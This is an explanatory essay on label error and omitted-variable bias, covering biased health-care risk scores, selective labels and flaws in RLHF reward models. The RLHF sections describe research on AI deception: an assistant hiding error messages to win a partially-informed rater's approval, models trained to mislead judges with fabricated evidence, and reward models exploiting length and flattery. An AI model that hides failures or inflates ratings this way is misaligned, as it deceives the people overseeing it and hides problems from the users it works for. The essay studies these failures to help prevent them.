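Let *T* be the target, the quantity that matters, and *L* the label. The error in the label is *e* = *L* − *T*. With plenty of data, a model trained to minimise squared error learns the average label for each set of inputs *x*:

E[*L* | *x*] = E[*T* | *x*] + E[*e* | *x*].

If the average error is the same for everyone, it shifts all the predictions equally and doesn't change the ranking. Individual errors may be large, but they cancel out over many cases, though training needs more data as a result. If the average error depends on who the person is, the predictions will include that error, and more data won't remove it.

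Suppose isolated residents have five health crises a year on average, and other residents have four. If a clerk loses one hospital record in five, regardless of whose it is, the recorded averages are 4 and 3.2. Isolated residents still have the higher average, though fewer people would exceed a fixed cut-off. Now suppose the clerk loses no records, but isolated residents reach hospital for only three crises in five, while other residents have relatives who call an ambulance every time. The recorded averages become 3 and 4, and the order reverses.

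Developers usually check a model by testing its predictions on cases set aside during training, but this won't catch the fault, because the labels of those cases have it too. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, divide the work into a measurement step, in which developers decide how the recorded data will represent the target, and a prediction step. Set-aside cases test only the prediction step, because nobody recorded the target. Many teams take the measurement step without noticing, when they pick a column in a database.

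The column used as a training label usually exists because someone needed it for another purpose. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, point out that American hospitals record diagnosis codes to send bills, and have incentives to report too many of some conditions and too few of others. The errors can also differ between groups. Women with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, can have different symptoms from men and may get treatment later, so labels drawn from clinical notes may record their illness less reliably. A missing diagnosis may be less trustworthy than a recorded one, because it can mean either that the patient was healthy or that nobody looked.

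### Spending in place of illness

American health systems run care-management programmes that offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to find candidates. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one widely used product. Unusually for outside researchers, they had its inputs, predictions and label, as well as data on the patients' later health.

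The product used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race, to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Predicting cost was a defensible choice, because sicker people generally receive more care and the programme was partly meant to save money. It was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used products, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

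Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. They asked whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. Writing *R* for the score and *H* for the patient's later health, this requires

E[*H* | *R* = *r*, Black] = E[*H* | *R* = *r*, white]

at every score *r*. When they put cost in place of *H*, the two sides were close. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An audit of the product's own predictions would have found little wrong.

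Black patients were less healthy than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of conditions depends partly on who gets a diagnosis, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

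The gap arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poverty can still keep people from care, for example when they can't get transport or time off work. Distrust of doctors and discrimination by them may also contribute. Black patients cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker, so the lower spending shows up only when comparing patients who are equally ill.

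Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction to find out how much this affected selection for the programme. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three models of their own with the same inputs and method but different labels. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

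| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share, while the other columns changed by less than five percentage points. Someone choosing among these models on accuracy alone could easily have thought the choice unimportant. The fault was in the label, since the inputs already contained enough information about illness to produce a very different list. Collecting more data, as the town did, would have been the wrong remedy here.

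Doctors had a chance to correct the scores but changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They planned to include similar improvements in later versions of the product.

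Later work has cast some doubt on the replacement label too. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, reanalysed the synthetic dataset that the original team had released to protect patients' privacy. They treated health as something nobody observes directly and estimated it from eight imperfect measures at once. At the same estimated health, white patients cost 21.9% more than Black patients. The number of active chronic conditions also differed strongly by race at the same estimated health, while avoidable cost and a blood test for kidney failure differed much less. (The paper's text and its table give the sign of these differences opposite meanings, so it is unclear which group the count of conditions favours.)

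Training on estimated health narrowed the racial gap in health conditions among people with equal scores more than adjusting the cost prediction for race did. This supports using several measures with different weaknesses, though the method assumes the measures are related only through health. If several of them depend on doctors' visits, people who rarely see a doctor will look healthier on all of those.

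### Outcomes outside the label

Even a perfect measure of illness might not identify the patients who would gain most from extra care. The health systems assumed that these were the sickest people, but some of the sickest may be too ill for extra care to help. The town's record of admissions has the same weakness.

Omitted payoff bias arises when the decision-maker cares about outcomes that the label does not contain. For example, a model may accurately predict whether a defendant released before trial will be re-arrested, but the judge deciding on release may also care whether the defendant's children will have anyone to look after them. Even an entirely correct record of re-arrests would contain nothing about the children, so cleaning up the record won't help.

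Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues devised for a child-welfare tool. You imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly, then ask what would still worry you. If the town knew exactly who would go into hospital next year, it still wouldn't know who would go nine days without a conversation. The test takes little effort, but it will miss this gap unless someone taking part thinks of loneliness.

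Selective labels are a different problem, in which people see the outcome of only some decisions. A court learns whether a defendant commits another offence before trial only if it releases that defendant. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge talks to them, releases the 60 who seem safest, and six of those are re-arrested. Of the other 40, 16 would have been re-arrested if released. The re-arrest rate for the whole group would therefore have been 22%, but a model trained on the released defendants predicts 10% for anyone with that file. If the court relies on that prediction and releases everyone with that file, it will see more than twice as many re-arrests as it expected.

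The error occurs because the judge used information that wasn't in the file. If the judge had released 60 people at random, their re-arrest rate would have been a fair guide to everyone's. Decisions made for bad reasons can also distort the data. If judges have detained many low-risk people from one neighbourhood, the records will contain few examples of such people doing well after release.

Past decisions can also change the outcome. Chen and colleagues describe models that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals had been treating the patients with asthma more aggressively, and the treatment worked. A hospital that relied on the prediction to send these patients home would have removed the care that kept them alive. The town could make the same mistake with residents whom nurses visited last year, since the visits may be why few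 of them were admitted.

### What raters can see

A rating is also a label, and some of its errors come from the rater's tastes, such as a liking for long or flattering answers. Others come from the rater seeing only part of what happened, so the system learns the value the rater would expect from what they saw. Lang and colleagues worked out what happens when the system then tries to increase that expected value.

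Let *J* be the average true value of what a policy does, and *J*_obs its average value as it appears to the rater. For some outcomes the rater's estimate is too high, and for others it is too low. Call the average amount of overestimation *E*⁺ and the average amount of underestimation *E*⁻. Then

*J*_obs − *J* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻.

Now compare the policy that the ratings favour with the policy that is truly best, and suppose that neither is optimal by the other's standard. The favoured policy looks better to the rater and is actually worse, so its *J*_obs − *J* must be larger. By the equation, either *E*⁺ has gone up or *E*⁻ has gone down. (The proof assumes that the same outcome always looks the same to the rater.)

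If *E*⁺ has gone up, the policy has gained approval partly by making the rater overestimate it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, and their definition doesn't require the system to intend anything. If *E*⁻ has gone down, the policy has lost some real value in making the rater underestimate it less. They call this overjustification, and their example is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting showing how hard they worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. At least one of the two failures must occur, and both can occur together.

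One of their examples involves an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. The rater sees only the log, and an empty log could mean that the assistant hid a failed installation or that it never tried. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6 because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix, and not trying 0. If the rater believes that an empty log means a hidden failure with probability *p*, the rater values an empty log at −6*p*. The assistant gets a better rating by hiding its errors whenever −6*p* is greater than −5, or *p* is below 5/6. A rater who is 80% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure would still value it at −4.8, and so would rate hiding an error above showing it.

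Greater suspicion causes the other failure. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and the installation works only one time in ten. Trying openly is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 on average, so the assistant should leave the computer alone. But the rater now values an empty log at −5.4, so the assistant scores better by attempting an installation that will probably fail, because the log then won't be empty.

The developer might be able to correct for this by modelling what the rater sees and believes. Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four versions of their examples, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training selected the wrong policy all four times. Training that accounted for the rater's limited view selected the right one three times, though they attribute one of those to luck. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing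 errors, so no number of ratings can establish how the rater values each case separately. Real raters' beliefs would also be much harder to specify.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler method, which is to train the value model only on the log the rater saw and give it the full record of what the assistant did afterwards. In ordinary training, the value model may read the full record from the start, and so learn from evidence the rater didn't have. The hope is that, once given the full record, the model will apply the rater's standards to facts the rater never saw. This is plausible where those facts resemble ones the rater has judged before, but a value model trained only on logs may handle a full record badly.

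*RLHS* (2025) instead simulates the consequences of an answer and lets the rater judge with hindsight. That would help with a bad recommendation whose effects show up in the simulation. It wouldn't help Joan if the simulated month included her hospital visits but not her evenings.

### More convincing wrong answers

Raters can miss things even when nothing is hidden, if they don't have time to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They trained the models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then asked people to judge answers from before and after training without telling them which were which. Judges had three minutes for a question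 and ten for a program, and were paid more for judging correctly.

For the questions, the researchers tried two value models. One was trained on human judgements from this kind of task, and the other on the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train on, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. Those test results agreed fairly well with human judges.

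| Training signal | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements on the task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, which made them easy to reject. After training, they were more consistent and their invented evidence was more persuasive. Wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that judges wrote.

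Wen and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. They calculated approval rates for wrong answers on items the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise in approval. Judges of the programs spent slightly longer on the later versions and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain the rise there. Most important, when the researchers trained on true correctness, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The flawed signal, rather than reinforcement learning as such, therefore seems responsible.

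The models were small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters, and the time limits were tight. Judges given an afternoon would have caught more errors. But companies often collect ratings from people who spend about a minute on each answer, which is less time than these judges had.

Newer results support this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback raised the share of answers with the top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the training also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies Lang and colleagues' analysis to AI agents that carry out long tasks, where evaluators may not have time to read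 everything the agent did. As these tasks grow longer, evaluators will usually see a smaller part of each one.

A rater may also answer without having a view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people will answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and may make up a preference on the spot. In two datasets of ratings, the inconsistent raters leaned in a particular direction, so averaging would not cancel out their answers. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of raters therefore matters a good deal, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because consistent raters may differ from the others in age or politics, or may apply a crude rule every time.

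### Comparing the label with the target

To check a label, the town should first write down its target in terms that someone could measure without using the existing database. "Need" is too vague, and "risk of admission" only restates the label. The town might choose the improvement in a resident's health and daily life after three months of weekly visits. It can then apply the Oracle Test to its current label. If a perfect prediction of admissions would leave part of this target unaddressed, the town needs another label for that part.

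It should next list everything that could change the label without changing the target. For admissions, the list might include whether anyone is there to call an ambulance, how far away the hospital is, whether the resident trusts doctors, and whether a nurse was already visiting. Ambulance crews and home carers will probably think of things the data team wouldn't. For ratings, the list should cover what the rater saw, how long they had, and whether the system could affect what they saw. Items that differ between groups of people matter most, because averaging won't remove their effects.

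The town then needs a sample in which someone has measured the target properly. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used an American health survey that asked people whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes and also gave everyone a blood test. A model trained to predict doctors' diagnoses underestimated the true risk in every group, with the largest errors for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Including race and ethnicity in the model's inputs didn't solve the problem, because it was still learning who gets a diagnosis. The survey revealed the error because it tested everyone, including people who never see a doctor.

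To measure the benefit of visits properly, the town might interview residents at length in their homes before and after a trial period. It should choose these residents at random from the whole population it serves, since a sample of past patients would leave out people hospitals never see. Within each range of model scores, it should randomly select which residents to offer visits, then compare the benefit for isolated residents with the benefit for everyone else. If isolated residents gain more than others at the same score, the label understates what a visit would do for them.

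Measuring benefit this way takes a fairly large trial, but a simpler survey of current wellbeing needs fewer people. If scores on the wellbeing scale typically vary by 10 points, surveying about 100 isolated residents and 100 others with similar model scores would give the town an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between the groups. The survey can't show who would gain most from a visit, but it can show whether the two groups differ in wellbeing despite their similar model scores. It should include several measures of wellbeing, in case isolated people answer one of them differently, perhaps because they have grown used to being alone.

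For ratings, the equivalent is to give a random sample of answers to people who have the full record and plenty of time. The developer can then calculate how often the ordinary raters approved an answer that the careful raters rejected, separately for cases where the important fact was visible and cases where it wasn't. The developer has to make this comparison both before and after training. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, ordinary judges approved 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after it, so a developer who checked the raters only at the start would have trusted the final scores far too much.

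## Calculating where the weight of a missing feature goes

The town can still go wrong after fixing its label. Suppose it now trains on the measured benefit of a visit, which is larger for lonely people, but has nurses' notes for only a few residents and so uses medical records as inputs instead. Isolation then affects the label but isn't among the inputs. The model can't give isolation a weight, so some of its influence shifts to the weights of the remaining features, and a little algebra shows how much.

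### What illness picks up

Let *x* be a resident's illness and *z* their isolation, and suppose the benefit of a visit is *b*·*x* + *c*·*z*. The model has only *x*. We can split isolation into a part that illness predicts and a remainder *u* that is unrelated to illness:

*z* = *d*·*x* + *u*.

The slope *d* is the number of extra points of isolation that go, on average, with one extra point of illness. (I leave out constants, which add the same amount to everyone's score.) Substituting this into the benefit gives

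benefit = (*b* + *c*·*d*)·*x* + *c*·*u*.

With plenty of data, a least-squares fit therefore gives illness the weight *b* + *c*·*d* instead of *b*. The difference, *c*·*d*, is the omitted-variable bias. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) describes it as the missing feature's "impact times its imbalance", where *c* is the impact and *d* is the imbalance. The score leaves out the rest of isolation's effect, *c*·*u*.

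Suppose the true benefit is 2·illness + 3·isolation. If *d* is 0.5, the fitted weight on illness is 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. If *d* is −1, perhaps because carers call daily on the sickest residents while healthier ones sit alone, the fitted weight is 2 + 3 × (−1) = −1. The table applies each weight to three residents.

| Resident | Illness | Isolation | True benefit | Score if *d* = 0.5 | Score if *d* = −1 |
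|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 4 | 14 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Alan | 4 | 0 | 8 | 14 | −4 |
| Meg | 5 | 4 | 22 | 17.5 | −5 |

With the weight of 3.5 on illness, Alan ranks well ahead of Ruth, although she would gain almost twice as much from a visit. Sick people are usually isolated, and Alan gets credit for that even though he isn't. With the weight of −1, illness counts against people, and Meg, who needs a visit most, comes last.

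If illness is the only information the town has, both weights are the best available, but it is a mistake to read them as a measure of how much illness matters. A manager who saw a weight of −1 would probably stop the project. Misreading a weight of 3.5 is a more ordinary error, and it is harder to notice because the weight looks sensible.

### When the relation changes after training

The fitted weight depends on *d*, which describes the town's residents and has nothing to do with what the town values. If *d* changes, the weight goes out of date.

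If a model has only one input, the ranking changes only when the sign of that input's weight changes. Most models have several inputs, so a change in the size of one weight can also alter the ranking. Suppose each recent fall adds 3 to the benefit, and falls are unrelated to illness or isolation. The model scores people at 3.5·illness + 3·falls, so someone with illness 2 and no falls gets 7, and someone with no illness and two falls gets 6. This ranking is right on average while *d* is 0.5, because the first person is likely to be a point more isolated. Then a charity starts befriending the sickest residents and *d* drops to 0. The expected benefits are now 4 and 6, but the model still ranks the first person higher, so the nurse goes to them.

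The programme could cause this change by itself. Nurses provide company, so a year of visits should leave the sickest residents less isolated. The town can watch for the change by phoning a random sample of residents each year and recalculating *d*, without collecting isolation data on everyone.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested a similar change on reward models. They took chatbot answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and used both scores to calculate which answer a user would prefer, counting instruction-following three times as heavily. The reward models were trained on the answers and these preferences, but not the scores. When the two qualities were uncorrelated in training, the models predicted the preferred answer in 69.3% of new pairs of the same kind and 64.5% of pairs from a set where the qualities were negatively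 correlated, compared with 50% for guessing. When the training correlation was 0.9, the figures were 67.6% and 57.8%. A developer who tested only on pairs like those in training would have seen a drop of less than two points.

The correlation is 0.63 in the full collection, so this case isn't unusual. But the models could detect both qualities in the text, and they had difficulty because few training examples separated the two. More data would eventually help these models, whereas it would not help a model whose inputs omit isolation.

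A cue can outweigh the content it stands for. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, trained reward models to recognise whether shoe reviews were favourable. In the training set, favourable reviews mentioned colour and unfavourable ones mentioned size. They varied this pattern in the test sets, and on the worst of them an ordinary reward model was right 31% of the time, compared with 49% for random scores.

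### Why comparisons shrink the weights

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, a form of logistic regression. In this kind of regression, leaving out a feature has a second effect, even if the feature is unrelated to everything in the model.

Mood explains in *Logistic Regression* why a missing feature shrinks the remaining weights. A logistic model assumes a fixed amount of randomness in people's choices. Suppose nurses compare pairs of possible visits and consider both illness and isolation, but the model includes only illness. Some of their choices will look erratic because the nurse preferred a less sick person who was more isolated. The model can't increase its assumed randomness, so it fits these choices by making every weight smaller.

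Matthews and Badi (2014), in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*, derived an approximation that covers both effects. For one included and one missing feature it is

fitted weight ≈ (*b* + *c*·*d*) / √(1 + 0.35·*c*²·*v*),

where *v* is the variance of the missing feature that the included one doesn't explain. For paired choices, *x* and *z* are the differences between the two options. With *b* = 2, *c* = 3, *v* = 1 and no relation between illness and isolation, the fitted weight on illness is about 1, half its true value. If *d* is 0.5 it is about 1.7. The two errors then partly cancel, and the weight looks better than it deserves to.

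The formula assumes that the missing feature follows a bell curve, and it slightly understates the shrinkage in some cases. In Mood's simulations, a true weight of 1 came out as 0.84 when the missing feature also had a weight of 1, and as 0.61 when the missing feature had a weight of 2. The formula gives 0.86 and 0.65. Randomisation doesn't prevent this shrinkage. In one of Matthews and Badi's simulated randomised trials, a true treatment effect of 0.5 shrank to 0.35.

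This often doesn't matter for a ranking. If the missing feature is unrelated to the others, all the weights shrink together and, as Mood notes, keep their signs and relative sizes. The smaller weight is also a fair description of how choices vary with illness across the whole set of pairs, but it understates how much illness matters to a nurse comparing two equally isolated people.

Comparing weights from different places can be misleading. If illness has a lower weight in the north of the town than in the south, the nurses in the north may care less about illness, or isolation may vary more there.

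The size of the scores also matters when a developer uses them to train a chatbot. The usual method balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that rescaling the reward is equivalent to changing this penalty, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty. The scores may therefore shrink most, and training may be weakest, on topics where the right answer depends on circumstances the reward model can't see.

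### Length, confidence and flattery

Omitted-variable bias can give weight to a feature that has no value. Suppose raters care whether an answer is correct but not how long it is, so *b* = 0 for length. A reward model can easily detect length but may be unable to check the facts. If correct answers tend to be longer, length gets a weight of *c*·*d*, and a chatbot can raise its score by padding its answers.

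*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists length, bullet points and a confident tone among the surface features that reward models exploit in this way. They can also exploit flattery. Ng and colleagues altered a set of questions in which the user offers a tentative answer, so that "Yes, you are right" usually appeared on correct replies. On the least favourable test set, where the phrase was a poorer guide to correctness, an ordinary reward model picked the correct reply 47% of the time, slightly less often than random scoring would.

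Faulty labels can also produce such weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, in which case *b* itself is above zero. Omission and faulty labels can look identical in ordinary preference data, because confident answers win in both cases. A developer can separate them by making an answer longer or more confident without changing its substance, then having raters and the reward model evaluate both versions. If the raters are indifferent but the reward model scores the altered version higher, the feature is a proxy for something else. If the raters also prefer the altered version, their taste is at least part of the cause.

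The results hold only for the kind of answers tested. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's reliance on a feature as its coefficient in the best linear approximation to the scores, over a given set of answers. Change the set and the coefficient changes, even though nobody has touched the reward model. They also point out that preference data alone don't fully determine which features are spurious. (Removing the reliance on one such feature can increase the reliance on another, which a later section takes up.)

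Some surface features help predict which answers people prefer, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as contaminants. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave ten language models four extra inputs: the length of an answer, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was and how closely it matched the prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the models scored below 0.74 from the text alone and up to 0.84 with the extra inputs. The features had weak effects individually and mattered mainly in combination. All four depend only on text the models already had, so a model can underuse a feature that is present in its input. The better predictions show that length goes along with people's choices, but they don't establish that it ought to count.

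### Averaging over people the model can't tell apart

The missing feature may belong to the rater rather than to the answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Its example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of the chatbot's users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, who may depend on it. The reward model's input doesn't include who made each choice, so the model learns that users prefer answers without the grant.

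On average, the grant information does more good than harm, since it helps a few people greatly and takes a moment of everyone else's time. Comparisons record which option a person preferred but not how much it mattered. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard reward model trained on unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of its comparisons that it wins.

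The Borda count can select an option that neither has the highest average benefit nor is the majority's first choice. Suppose the town's helpline can offer a caller a weekly phone call, details of a social club, or news about parking. Of 100 residents, 60 are isolated and value these at 10, 5 and 0. The other 40 value them at 0, 2 and 1.

| Offer | Average value | Share beating the phone call | Share beating the club | Share beating parking | Borda count |
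|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 6.0 | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Social club | 3.8 | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Parking news | 0.4 | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The phone call has the highest average value, and most residents prefer it to either alternative. But the reward model ranks the club first because everyone likes the club better than parking. If the town had left parking out of the comparisons, the phone call would have won. The isolated residents could also get their call by claiming to prefer parking to the club, which would cut the club's count to 40%. Borda voting is well known for rewarding such misreporting.

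A Borda ranking isn't always worse. It gives less influence to people with the most extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous. They also proved that a Borda ranking orders options the same way average value does when hidden context makes each option's value vary independently and with the same distribution. But no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone, however many it has.

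The town could ask people to rate each option instead, and least-squares regression on true values recovers the average. But real ratings also depend on a hidden feature, how each person uses the scale, so one person's 7 may be another's 9. *PEBS* (2026) observes that pooling such raters produces a model of an average rater who matches no actual person. Skipping the reward model and training the chatbot directly on the comparisons, a method known as direct preference optimisation, doesn't help either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this method has the same aggregation problem, because it too contains no theory of whose preferences count.

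Lang and colleagues analysed a case in which the rater lacked information. Here the model lacks information that the raters have, so it averages over different people's choices instead of over one rater's guesses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also developed a way to detect hidden context. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, and they calculate how much of the variation in scores the answers explain. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. The model received no labels showing which criterion the rater was using. In one version of the model, the share of variation explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two together.

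An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. Using the pessimistic end of the range of scores cut this to 13% in the better version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

A low share is a reason to look for a missing feature, but carelessness among raters also lowers it. A high share can be misleading too. If every nurse judges from a file that leaves out isolation, their choices won't vary with it, so the measure won't detect the omission.

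### When people write the questions they judge

Hidden context does more damage if it also affects which cases people see. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of doctors who ask a chatbot about specialist topics and like the jargon-filled answers they get. A reward model could learn to favor jargon for specialist questions, even when a frightened patient asks about the same disease. The user's expertise is a confounder, meaning it influences both the question and the preference.

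To measure the effect, the researchers returned to the helpfulness and harmlessness data, where the two groups of raters had also seen very different prompts. They used an existing version with artificial labels for how each group would have judged the other's prompts, and varied how often a rater's aim matched the type of prompt. They gave the reward models each rater's aim. When aim and prompt type always matched in training, all three model designs scored under 55% on mismatched cases, close to chance.

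Supplying the missing feature was not enough by itself, because it always matched the kind of prompt in the training data. Accuracy improved in all three designs as mismatched cases became more common in training, and it improved further in designs that separated the description of the text from the rater's aim. Developers have a harder task, since they usually don't know a user's aim and would have to ask for it or infer it.

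The town could easily create this problem by having its social-care nurses rate only visits to lonely people and its wound nurses rate only visits to people with dressings. It then couldn't tell from the ratings how a social-care nurse would rate a visit to a wound patient, even if it recorded which team each nurse belongs to. Swapping a random share of the files between teams will solve this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also regard random allocation across a representative group of people as the best standard.

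### Bounding the error when nobody can measure the feature

Sometimes the town can't collect the missing feature, even for a sample. It can still ask how strong the feature would have to be to change the result. Cinelli and Hazlett rewrote the formula for omitted-variable bias so that the answer needs only two judgements, both expressed as shares. Let *A* be the share of the remaining variation in benefit that isolation would account for, once the model has used its other inputs. Let *B* be the share of the remaining variation in illness that isolation would account for. Then

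|bias| = *se* × √(*df* × *A* × *B* / (1 − *B*)),

where *se* is the standard error of the fitted weight and *df* the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of residents minus the number of weights. Standard software reports both.

Suppose the town has measured the benefit of visits for about 400 residents and found a weight on illness of 3.5, with a standard error of 0.5. If isolation accounts for 20% of the remaining variation in benefit and 10% of the variation in illness, the bias is 0.5 × √(400 × 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.9), or about 1.5. Subtracting this gives the true weight of 2. If the town assumes only that the shares are at most 40% and 10%, the bias could be as large as 2.1 in either direction, and the true weight lies between 1.4 and 5.6. The town can then be fairly confident that illness increases the benefit of a visit, but not that it matters more than a fall.

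The robustness value condenses this into one number, the share that a missing feature would have to reach on both counts to reduce the weight to zero. With *f* equal to the weight divided by its standard error and by √*df*, it is

RV = ½(√(*f*⁴ + 4*f*²) − *f*²).

In the town's case, *f* is 0.35 and the robustness value is 29%. A feature below 29% on both counts can't explain away the effect of illness. A feature below 29% on only one count could still explain it away if it is strong enough on the other, as *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) points out.

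Cinelli and Hazlett suggest estimating the two shares by comparing the missing feature with one the researcher has measured. In a study of attacks on villages in Darfur, people who had been injured scored 0.097 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 measuring favourable attitudes to peace. The robustness value was 13.9%. The attackers had singled out women for sexual violence, so a researcher could argue that no hidden feature was likely to predict injury better than gender did. A hidden feature as strong as gender would account for 1% of the variation in injury and 12% of the variation in attitudes, and would leave 77% of the estimated effect.

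That argument depends on knowing how the attacks happened. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) cautions that we have no inherent reason to expect measured features to be a good guide to unmeasured ones, and *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls the use of such comparisons an open problem. The comparison looks particularly weak for the town. The town keeps its records to manage illness, so even the strongest feature in them may be a poor guide to the importance of company.

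More data won't settle the matter either. Quadrupling the number of residents would halve the standard error but double √*df*, so the bound wouldn't change. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that data alone can't refute even the assumption that the bias is zero.

The bound also assumes that the missing feature affects the outcome. If the town went back to using hospital admissions as its label, and isolation had little effect on admissions, *A* would be close to zero and the result would look very robust, but only as a result about admissions. The formula above is for linear regression, so it doesn't cover the shrinkage in reward models. It also describes the people in the data, so a later change in *d* can take the weight outside the bound. The town couldn't tell from even a tight bound on the weight that Ruth is the one who loses her visit.

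### Can a method recover the hidden feature?

Several recent methods are meant to separate the real reasons for people's choices from the features that accompany them. Ng and colleagues give the clearest account of when this is possible. In the simpler case, the developer can name the misleading cue, such as length or agreement with the user. The method compresses each answer into two sets of variables, one tied to the cue and one independent of it, and trains the reward model only on the second. This raised worst-case accuracy from 31% to 60% on the shoe reviews and from 47% to 63% on the flattery test.

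These gains are real, but the results are still far from perfect. The method also treats only variables that are independent of the cue as worth keeping. When the cue is length, removing everything that goes with it may also remove some of the completeness, because a complete answer often has to be long.

Ng and colleagues prove that comparing raters can still make recovery possible when nobody can name the cue. Every rater must respond to all the features that should count, and no misleading feature may influence every rater. A feature that raters ignore can't generally be recovered, and one that misleads all of them can't be told apart from a real reason. Their experiments cover only the case where the developer names the cue. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) similarly divides a reward model's internal variables into causal and non-causal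 factors, and tests the result on length and flattery, two cues researchers already knew about.

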